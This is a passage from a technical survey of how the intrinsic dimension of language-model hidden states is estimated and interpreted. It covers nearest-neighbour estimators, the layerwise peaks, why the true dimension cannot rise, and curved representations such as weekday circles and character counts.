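The simplest estimator, TwoNN, uses only r₁ and r₂, the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Facco and colleagues introduced it in 2017, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. Suppose that the points spread evenly over an n-dimensional surface, and draw a ball around one of them that just reaches its second neighbour. The first neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in this ball. The chance that r₁ is less than a fraction u of r₂ is therefore the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is uⁿ. It follows that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/n, so the estimate is the reciprocal of the average over all N points:

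n ≈ [(1/N) Σ log(r₂/r₁)]⁻¹.

If the second neighbour is typically 1.1 times as far away as the first, the logarithm is 0.095 and the estimated dimension is about 10. If it is only 1.01 times as far, the estimate is about 100. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be at almost the same distance.

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, applies the same reasoning to the k nearest neighbours of a single point:

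n ≈ [(1/(k − 1)) Σ log(r_k/r_j)]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

With k = 5, this is the formula that Kataiwa and colleagues used on embedding tables. Studies of language models mostly use a third estimator, GRIDE, which compares the distances from a point to its neighbours of rank k and 2k. In n dimensions, a ball needs a radius 2^(1/n) times as large to hold twice as many points, so the ratio of the two distances is about 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.017 in 40. A larger k measures the dimension at a larger scale, which reduces the influence of noise but increases that of curvature and uneven density.

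Schulte and Rügamer scattered 5,000 points evenly in balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and maximum likelihood underestimated the dimension, by more as it grew.

### The rise and fall

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) described the pattern in transformers trained on proteins and images. In three sizes of the protein model ESM-2, TwoNN estimates peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. They then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three models, although the width of the vectors ranged from 480 to 2,560. In the image model iGPT, the estimates peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped only to about 22. The preliminary results for language were less regular, with three peaks in Llama 2 70B.

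*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) is the main study on language models. It tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B, which all have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. The inputs were batches of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long, from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

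The estimated dimensions are in the tens, about a hundredth of the models' width. In four of the five models, a peak in dimension starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models have a second peak near the last layer, which is smaller than the first except in OLMo.

Two controls suggest that the main peak depends on what the model has learned. It is absent in untrained models and grows during Pythia's training. It also mostly disappears when the researchers shuffle the words of the corpus before cutting it into sequences. (For a given model and corpus, the scale k they chose for shuffled text differs from the one for normal text by up to a factor of four. This probably matters little, because they chose each k from a range where the estimate was nearly constant.)

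Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. The classifiers became worse at recovering the length of the input from the start of the peak onwards, but were most accurate at detecting swapped words or nonsensical substitutions during the peak. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage at which the model first forms an abstract representation of the text. Valeriani and colleagues had instead found the most meaningful representations in the dip after the peak, so a high dimension estimate is not a reliable sign of meaning across different kinds of model.

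Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, models with an earlier peak predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the prediction loss). A higher peak also went with a lower loss, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### One text instead of many

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured a different point cloud, the states at all positions in a single text. They estimated a separate dimension for each of 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens, using four of Cheng and colleagues' five models (all but OLMo).

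The estimates again peak in the early to middle layers, but two other findings seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Shuffling the tokens of a text raises the peak instead of flattening it. Texts with a higher estimated dimension also have a higher prediction loss, in all four models and from the early layers on.

The findings are compatible because they concern different sets of points. The tokens of one coherent text share a topic, which keeps their states similar, and shuffling the tokens destroys some of that similarity. States from thousands of unrelated texts have no common topic. Viswanathan and colleagues typically estimate a dimension of about 10 for a single text and about 40 for a whole dataset. The correlations with loss also differ, because one compares texts that the same model predicts well or poorly, while the other mostly compares models.

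To explain the link with loss, Viswanathan and colleagues first note that the unembedding is linear, so the token scores have nearly the same estimated dimension as the final states (the correlation between the two is 0.98). They then suggest that scores that vary in more dimensions tend to give more spread-out probabilities. In their toy model, the next-token probabilities are uniformly distributed over all the ways to divide a total of 1 among D + 1 options. The average entropy is then about log D − 0.42 for large D, so doubling D adds about 0.69 nats. Real predictions are far from uniformly distributed, and in Llama 3 the correlation between the dimension of the scores and the entropy is 0.6.

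### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that none of these studies measures dimension in the mathematical sense. They note that TwoNN, maximum likelihood and GRIDE are all meant to estimate the pointwise dimension from the first section, and they prove that the layers of a neural network cannot increase this dimension.

The proof relies on the layers being Lipschitz. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L:

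|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y.

Matrix multiplication, ReLU, softmax and the usual normalisation steps all have this property, and so does any chain of functions that have it.

Suppose the inputs near x have dimension n, so that the share of them within distance r of x shrinks like rⁿ. Every input within r/L of x ends up within r of f(x), so the share of outputs within r of f(x) is at least a constant times (r/L)ⁿ. Since L is fixed, this share cannot shrink faster than rⁿ, and the dimension at f(x) is at most n. A similar argument works for the Hausdorff dimension, because if small pieces cover the inputs, their images cover the outputs and are at most L times as wide.

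Continuity alone would not prevent the dimension from rising. Hilbert's space-filling curve is a continuous function that maps a line segment onto an entire square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2. It can do so because there is no limit to how much it stretches very small distances.

In a language model, the states in every layer have dimension zero, as the previous section explained. Schulte and Rügamer show that this holds even if prompts can have any finite length. The measured rise therefore cannot be a rise in the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also find rising estimates in image networks, even among images of a single category.

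### Does the theorem apply to attention?

Unlike the Lipschitz components listed above, standard attention is not Lipschitz if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. The attention weights depend on dot products, which grow with the vectors' length, so a tiny movement of a very long vector can switch a head's attention from one position to another.

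Attention is Lipschitz if the vectors have a maximum length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that the Lipschitz constant L then grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) notes that trained networks meet the necessary conditions automatically. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that this is because a finite set of inputs is always bounded. In many models, the normalisation step before each attention layer also limits the vectors' length.

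The exception is also harmless because the pointwise dimension at x depends only on arbitrarily small balls around x, so the proof needs a limit on stretching only near x. Attention is a smooth function, so it has such a limit near every point. For token inputs, the layers don't have to be Lipschitz at all, because the argument from counting prompts works for any function, including the discontinuous routing step in models that send each vector to a few of many feed-forward layers.

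A more serious gap between the theorem and the measurements is that the theorem compares a layer's whole input with its whole output, while most studies of language models follow only the vector at the last position. Attention computes the new vector there from the vectors at all positions, so it can gain dimensions from the others without violating the theorem.

Vision transformers are a clear example. Many of them have an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. Its starting vector is the same for every image, so the starting vectors form a single point, which has dimension zero. After a few layers, the vector at this position depends on the image, so its true dimension rises if images vary continuously. Schulte and Rügamer measured this position in their experiments on vision transformers.

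In language models, the argument therefore works only if the inputs are discrete. Someone who accepts the support hypothesis would see no contradiction between the theorem and the estimates of about 40 dimensions for the last state. If the tokens were a sample from a six-dimensional surface, a prompt of 20 tokens could vary in up to 120 dimensions, and the theorem would allow the last state to have that many too.

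### What pushes the estimates up?

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the pattern. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They then used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the last states at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

The width of the residual stream cannot explain a change in dimension, because it stays at 4,096 throughout. The average cosine similarity between states cannot explain it either, because it hardly varies with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

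The distances between neighbours, however, grow through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the dimension estimates. Later, the distances to far neighbours grow slightly faster, and the estimates fall a little. The vectors' lengths follow almost the same curve as the distances, so Schulte and Rügamer consider the growing lengths a very likely cause.

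Growing lengths cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimators use only ratios. The following example starts with typical distances of 10 and 11 and changes them in three ways:

| Change | r₁ | r₂ | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 1.100 | 10 |
| All vectors double in length | 20 | 22 | 1.100 | 10 |
| Both distances grow by 10 | 20 | 21 | 1.050 | 20 |
| Both squared distances grow by 300 | 20 | 20.5 | 1.026 | 39 |

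The last row shows roughly what happens if a layer adds to each state a vector unrelated to the existing states and to the other added vectors. In a high-dimensional space, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to the states and to each other, so they increase every squared distance between states by about the same amount. The dimension estimate rises because the states now differ in many new directions.

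Schulte and Rügamer's last measurement fits this account. They compute an entropy that measures how evenly the variance of the centred states spreads over perpendicular directions. This entropy is the logarithm of the variance-based effective rank from the section on training. In all three models, it rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. The two curves are also similar in image networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions.

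This is a plausible account of the shape of the curves, but two quantities can rise and fall together without measuring the same thing. Points scattered at random along the closed curve in 768 dimensions from the section on training would have almost the highest possible entropy, but TwoNN would estimate their dimension at about 1. There is also evidence from language models that the two kinds of measure can differ. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) varied how the sentences in a dataset were composed and compared a nearest-neighbour type of dimension with a linear one. They report a "striking contrast", in which the nearest-neighbour dimension reflects the meaning of the sentences and the linear dimension reflects their superficial form.

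### Dimension at a stated scale

A ball of wool looks three-dimensional from a metre away and like a one-dimensional thread up close. Because it consists of a finite number of atoms, its dimension is zero in the limit of zero radius. That limit is correct, but it doesn't describe the ball or the thread. Token embeddings are also a finite set of points, so the estimates of their dimension describe distances well above zero, where there are neighbours to compare.

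At those distances, a Lipschitz map can raise the estimated dimension. For example, a map can send each of 10,000 random points on a circle to the point with the same angle θ on the closed curve in 768 dimensions. This map is Lipschitz, with L about 4,350, and the true dimension is 1 before and after. On the circle, the 64th neighbour is about twice as far away as the 32nd, so GRIDE gives 1. On the curve, many of these neighbours lie on other bends at nearly equal distances, so the 64th is only about 1.04 times as far away as the 32nd, and GRIDE gives about 20. TwoNN still gives 1, because the two nearest neighbours lie on the same short stretch.

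So the theorem shows that the estimates are not the dimension of an underlying surface, which is how many studies describe them. They may still be right at the scale at which researchers made them. Cheng and colleagues write that the dimension of real data almost always depends on scale. They looked for a plateau, a range of k over which the estimate hardly changes, and typically settled on a k of about 32. Halving or doubling k left the curves almost unchanged. Facco and colleagues had proposed a similar check with TwoNN, repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller random samples of the data. A plateau makes the estimate less arbitrary, but it does not extend to radius zero.

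Even at a fixed k, the estimate can measure different things in different datasets. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) built datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. They measured the last states in Qwen3-8B and seven other models.

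States of the same noun tend to cluster together. If each noun occurs m times and the estimator compares neighbours k/2 and k, there are three cases:

| Neighbourhood | Neighbours compared | What the estimate reflects |
|---|---|---|
| k < m | Both can belong to the same noun | How one noun varies with context |
| k/2 < m ≤ k | The nearer can, the farther cannot | A mixture |
| k/2 ≥ m | Both belong to other nouns | How different nouns are arranged |

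The estimates changed where this count predicts. When Osman and colleagues plotted them against k/m, the curves for six scales from 16 to 512 nearly coincided and rose sharply between k/m = 1 and k/m = 2.

This can reverse a comparison. With k at 128, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so on average there were fewer than four examples per noun and over 200 per preposition. The noun estimates therefore described how different nouns were arranged, while the preposition estimates described the contexts of single prepositions. With 25 words of each class and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

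In this test, the rise in the middle layers appeared whether or not the neighbours shared a noun. In the dataset with a single noun, all 10,000 states start from the same row of the embedding table, so everything the estimator measures later comes from the context. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only in the mixed case. Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact, because same-noun clusters loosen in those layers and let other nouns into the neighbourhood. The late peaks that Cheng and colleagues found might have a similar cause, since their texts ended in a natural mix of common and rare words.

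Duplicate vectors also complicate any attempt to measure the rise from the embedding table itself, because texts that end in the same token can have identical last vectors before the first layer. For a common word such as "the", the 32nd and 64th neighbours could both be at distance zero, and the ratio of their distances would be undefined. The starting point of the curve therefore depends on how the researchers handle duplicates.

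### Do the estimates predict anything?

The best argument for measuring dimension at a stated scale is that it can track changes researchers care about. *Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each token's state in the last layer, usually its 128 nearest neighbours in a sample of 60,000 states. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a set of dialogues clearly lowered the average estimate for new dialogues from the same source, but hardly changed it for Wikipedia or Reddit.

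In another experiment, small transformers learned addition modulo 197, where the result starts again from 0 after 196. Such models can memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, and this delayed improvement is called grokking. In runs that showed grokking, the average dimension estimate on the training data began to drop at about the time accuracy on new sums began to rise. In runs with too little training data to generalise, the estimate rose and then stayed mostly flat. The true dimension could not have distinguished the runs, because the 197², or 38,809, possible sums give only a finite set of points, whose dimension is always zero.

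The same measure fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch of training a model to recognise emotions, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. The paper treats such values as relative because they depend on the sample and neighbourhood sizes, and advises against comparing them between architectures.

Differences between kinds of text are also fairly consistent across models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared simpler and more complex sentence structures, such as clauses joined by "and" with clauses nested inside one another. The more complex structures gave higher dimension estimates in all six models tested. Given Osman and colleagues' results, such comparisons are convincing only if the two sets of sentences end in a similar variety of words.

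Viswanathan and colleagues used the estimates to detect malicious prompts. A linear classifier given only the estimated dimension at each layer of Llama 3 separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained as a safety filter, scored 53% to 80%. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on examples from the same datasets. In one dataset, the harmless prompts were ordinary documents from the Pile, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a style of writing rather than an attack.

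## Where do curves and surfaces inside a model come from if its inputs are discrete?

A finite set of states can lie close to a curve, as the 12 hour marks on a clock face lie on a circle. This can happen if the text depends on a quantity with a natural order, such as the date or the length of a line, and the model places the states for successive values next to each other. Researchers have found many such arrangements in the residual stream and can partly explain why they form. It is harder to establish whether the parts of the curve between the observed states play any role in the model's computation.

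### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few of them. The researchers grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then plotted the part of each state that a group accounts for. One group in GPT-2 responds to days of the week. In its plot, the states form seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Another group arranges the months in the same way.

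A model can contain a circle without using it. GPT-2 answers only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and guessing would get about 7 right. Mistral 7B answers 31 and Llama 3 8B answers 29. To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the state at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire state. In Mistral, they also tried positions across the plane, inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle encodes the day.

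### Why a circle?

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to a symmetry in text. The symmetry is that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this produces the circles in word-embedding models and report that their predictions also match large language models.

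A small example shows how this works. Number the days from 0 to 6, and suppose that a day's association with itself is 1, with each neighbouring day ½, and with every other day 0. A model with few dimensions to spare should use them for the patterns that account for most of this 7-by-7 table. Because the table looks the same from every day, those patterns are waves. Give day j the value cos(2πkj/7), where k is a whole number. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for day j,

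½·cos(2πk(j − 1)/7) + cos(2πkj/7) + ½·cos(2πk(j + 1)/7) = (1 + cos(2πk/7))·cos(2πkj/7).

This is the same wave times a factor that measures how much of the table the wave accounts for. The factor is 1.62 for k = 1, 0.78 for k = 2 and 0.10 for k = 3. It is 2 for k = 0, but that wave gives every day the same value. Sine waves have the same factors. With two dimensions, the best choice is therefore the cosine and sine for k = 1, which put day j at (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), so the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle. With more dimensions, the waves for k = 2 add ripples to the circle.

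Nothing in this calculation is continuous, so a circle of weekdays is no evidence that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

Karkada and colleagues also found that the months keep their arrangement even after they removed every sentence in which two months appear together. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects which words occur together. For months, it could be the season, which also affects how often words like "snow" appear nearby. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths in embeddings of musical chords.

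### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a curve, in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Source code, old emails and many other documents keep every line below a fixed number of characters. To continue such text, the model must predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. In one test prompt, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would exceed the limit because it needs ten more, including its space and full stop. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters itself.

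The character count starts from token lengths, which are encoded in the embedding table. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the rows for tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle with a ripple. Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running total. At the start of a line, each head attends only to the previous newline, and after a certain number of tokens it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead. Since tokens average about four characters, this switch gives a rough count. For example, a head that attends only to the newline for the first 8 tokens contributes an estimate of about 32 characters. The head adds a correction if the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads in the first two layers reach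 0.97.

The researchers averaged the early-layer states for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six perpendicular directions account for 95% of their variance. The outputs of each head in the first layer lie almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only in the sum of the heads' outputs.

The model stores the count along a curve in six dimensions, although a linear regression also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. On a straight line, 150 points would either lie too close together to tell apart or need some vectors to be far longer than others, and normalisation would remove most of the difference in length. Using 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the residual stream. The curve ripples for the same reason the circle of weekdays does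 when it has extra dimensions.

The bends are also useful for computation. The model stores the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve, and to detect that a line is nearly full, it has to compare the current count i with the width k. An attention head does this with a rotation. Simplify both curves to a circle, with the count at (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width at (cos ωk, sin ωk). If the head rotates the count forward by an angle ωm, where m is a fixed number of characters, the dot product of the two vectors becomes

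cos(ω(k − i − m)).

This is largest when exactly m characters remain, whatever the line's width. If the model stored i and k as plain numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak at the end of the line.

In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count vectors and width vectors is at most about 0.25. After the head's matrices act on them, it is close to 1 when the width slightly exceeds the count. Several heads align the vectors this way, each with a different offset. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the others respond differently, so the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two cases.

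Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. If we randomly pick one position before a newline and one other position from real text, the first lies further toward the newline side of this boundary 91% of the time.

Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve's six dimensions. Deleting them from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average state for 42 characters and added the average for another count. The model's newline prediction changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

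They also used the mechanism to construct an illusion by inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt. This string is a delimiter in records of code changes, where a line count might sensibly restart. Heads that normally attend to the previous newline then attended partly to "@@", and the newline prediction broke down. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the line-wrapping set-up on open models and finds features that peak at particular positions in the line.

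### Beliefs about a hidden state

Probabilities are another source of curves and surfaces, because they can take any value between 0 and 1 even though tokens are discrete. Suppose a source of text is permanently in one of two equally likely hidden states. In state 1 it emits *a* 80% of the time and *b* 20% of the time, and in state 2 the reverse. The probability of state 1 is 0.8 after reading *a*, 0.94 after *aa*, and 0.5 after *ab*. Every text corresponds to a point on the line segment from 0 to 1. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to 1, so each text corresponds to a point in a triangle. Texts of limited length give only finitely many of these points, but longer texts give more.

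These probabilities, called "beliefs", contain everything in the past text that helps predict the next token. In 2024, Shai and others trained transformers on sources with known hidden states and found that the models' internal states reproduce the predicted arrangement of beliefs, which is often a fractal. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when several such sources run at once.

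They combined five processes, each with beliefs that vary in two dimensions. Three of the processes emit one of 3 symbols at each step, and the other two emit one of 4. Each combination of symbols is a single token, which makes 3³·4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of the text. Nothing in a token such as 347 shows that it stands for five symbols. The model could track the probability of every combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5·2 = 10. If the processes are independent, the second method loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the probability of any combination.

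The trained models use the second method. About 11 dimensions account for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, while the separate beliefs would need 10 and the joint beliefs 135. The subspaces for the five processes are also nearly perpendicular. The main experiments used a residual stream of 120 entries, which is too narrow for all 242 dimensions of the joint beliefs. Models with 480 entries gave similar results, so lack of room does not explain the finding.

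The preference persists even when it makes predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the processes together because the model has no way to identify the random ones. The models still settled at about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They used more dimensions only later in training, and only when the noise was high enough.

The separation already appears in the embedding table, which has only about 12 non-negligible singular values. That is the expected number if each 3-symbol process arranges its symbols as a triangle, in two dimensions, and each 4-symbol process as a tetrahedron, in three (3·2 + 2·3 = 12). The 432 tokens therefore lie close to a 12-dimensional linear subspace, but within it they are the possible combinations of corners, not samples from a smooth surface.

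These were four-layer models trained on artificial sequences, most only eight tokens long. Large language models may separate independent parts of the world in the same way, as Shai and colleagues expect, but this is much harder to check with natural text because nobody knows its hidden states.

### Features as sets of values with distances

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a more general theory. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the hues on a colour wheel. Its first hypothesis is that the model gives each value its own direction, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If so, the directions have the same topology as the values. An interval of values produces a curve and a cycle produces a loop, but a feature with m separate values produces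 m separate points. On this theory, weekdays form a continuous circle only if the model represents something continuous, such as the time within the week.

The second hypothesis is about distance. If two values are a short distance s apart, the cosine similarity of their directions is g(s²), where g is a smooth function that falls as s grows. The directions are vectors of length 1, so the squared distance between them is

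2 − 2g(s²) ≈ −2g′(0)·s²,

because g(0) = 1. Every short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for a path of any length. Distances measured along the curve then reveal distances between the values, up to a choice of unit. For seven separate days the theorem is empty, since there are no continuous paths from one day to another.

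The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 provide a partial test. Their states lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but later years are further apart. The spacing fits well (correlation 0.99) if the distance between two years is the difference in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after equal spacing had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Dates of the year fit an evenly spaced circle without such an adjustment (correlation 0.97), but these were embeddings of short phrases from an OpenAI embedding model.

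### Tokens as regions of a surface

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) assumes a continuous surface from the start. Its central hypothesis is that at each layer, all the states that any text can produce lie on a smooth, connected manifold with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The token embeddings lie on the first manifold. The unembedding divides the last one into regions, one for each token, according to which token scores highest, so choosing a token amounts to rounding a continuous meaning to one of V values.

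If the four-token table from the first section is a tied unembedding, the region for a consists of all vectors within 45 degrees of (1, 0). These are also the vectors closer to a than to any other token, so the regions form a Voronoi partition. The closest token always has the highest score here only because the four rows have the same length. If row b were (0, 2), the vector (0.6, 0.4) would still be closest to a, but b would have the higher score, 0.8 against 0.6.

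Mabrok proves that on a k-dimensional manifold, the average squared rounding error can fall no faster than V^(−2/k) as the vocabulary size V grows. With k = 20, halving the squared error would take at least about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as many tokens. The theorem requires the token vectors to lie on the same manifold as the final states, which is doubtful because Deng and colleagues found that the two have quite different distributions in Llama 3.2 1B.

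To test the theory, Mabrok collected about 1,800 states per layer from six models and estimated their dimension with TwoNN:

| Model | Width | Highest estimate | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% |

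The estimates rise and fall with depth as the previous section described. They are consistent with a manifold of about 20 dimensions but, like the estimates for token embeddings, do not show that one exists. As with the tokens, the hypothesis also rules something out only if it limits how sharply the surface bends. Mabrok cites Robinson and colleagues' evidence against a manifold of token embeddings and therefore concentrates on the later layers, but the hypothesis still places the tokens on a smooth manifold.

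A second prediction concerns the margin, the gap between the two highest token scores. For small ε, the share of states with a margin below ε should be proportional to ε, so a log-log plot should have a slope of 1. The measured slopes, between 0.87 and 1.12, agree well with this, but almost any cloud of states would produce similar values. A narrow strip along a boundary contains a share of the points proportional to its width, whether the points lie on a surface or fill the whole space. The prediction does not involve the dimension k, so the test cannot distinguish a low-dimensional manifold from a cloud that fills the whole space.

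### Testing the positions in between

Interventions at observed values show that a model uses those points on a curve, but not that it uses the points between them. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, substituted only states averaged at whole-number character counts. Testing the whole curve requires placing a state between the observed ones and checking that the model treats it as an intermediate value. Such states should also occur when the model reads ordinary text. A gradual change in the output is not enough, because continuity guarantees it, as it does for blends of token embeddings.

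In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven average weekday states at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the state along the curve, the probability of each answer rose and fell in calendar order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. The curve is clearly the better route between days. However, halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model only divides its probability between the two names, which continuity alone could explain.

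Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment at layer 2, where most of the model's computation is still to come. Equal steps along the curve now hardly changed the output near each day but changed it rapidly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change to the layer-2 state affects the state at layer 28. This sensitivity has seven minima, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. The result at layer 28 was probably smooth because few layers remain after it to sharpen the differences.

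They then looked for anything that might belong between two days. Time of day was the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the state towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifts it towards Wednesday. Clock times also shift the state this way, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shift it by similar amounts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by only about a minute. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle's plane, one that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

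When a sentence leaves the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state moves inwards along the line from the centre to one day instead of around the circle, so uncertainty does not fill the gaps either. When the two days are equally likely, the state's distance from the centre is 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence names one day with certainty.

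Context mostly shifts the states for all seven weekdays together. In ordinary web text, this scatters the states for each weekday so widely that they seem to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues removed this shared shift by replacing the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven resulting states. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

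This is good evidence that weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. The sensitivity results are the least certain part of the evidence. Much of their pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names, although a weaker version remains without them. It is also not yet clear whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states that real text produces. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, because language has only seven names for them.

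Character counts would allow a stricter test, because the right answer at an intermediate position is known. A researcher could fit a curve through the model's states for only 30, 40, 50 and 60 characters, move the state to the interpolated position for 45, and check whether the model breaks lines as it does after 45 real characters. Artificial sources with known hidden states would allow an even more exact test, because a formula gives the correct next-token probabilities for any belief about the hidden state, including one that no training text produces. A researcher could move the model's state to the position for that belief and compare its output with the correct probabilities.

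## What does this mean for tools that read vectors as tokens or directions?

Researchers who study how language models work often need to say what an internal vector represents. They may list the tokens whose vectors are nearest to it, or split it into a sum of directions whose meanings they know. Both depend on what counts as "near".

### Points or directions?

According to a popular argument, token vectors are better thought of as directions than as points. The score of token i is a dot product,

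e_i·h = |e_i|·|h|·cos θ,

where e_i is the token's row in the unembedding, h is the final vector and θ is the angle between them. The distance between e_i and h plays no part. Layer normalisation also removes the length of the vectors that the layers and the unembedding receive.

The argument is right that distance gives the wrong ranking. Suppose h is (1.5, 0.5) and the unembedding has three rows:

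| Token | Row | Distance from h | Dot product with h | Cosine similarity with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.990 |
| Y | (2, 2) | 1.58 | 4.00 | 0.894 |
| Z | (0.3, 0.1) | 1.26 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

X is the nearest token, but the model gives Y a probability of 88%. If h were twice as long, the scores would keep their order, but Y would become the nearest token. The two measures are related by

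|h − e_i|² = |h|² + |e_i|² − 2·e_i·h,

so they are certain to give the same ranking only if all the rows have the same length.

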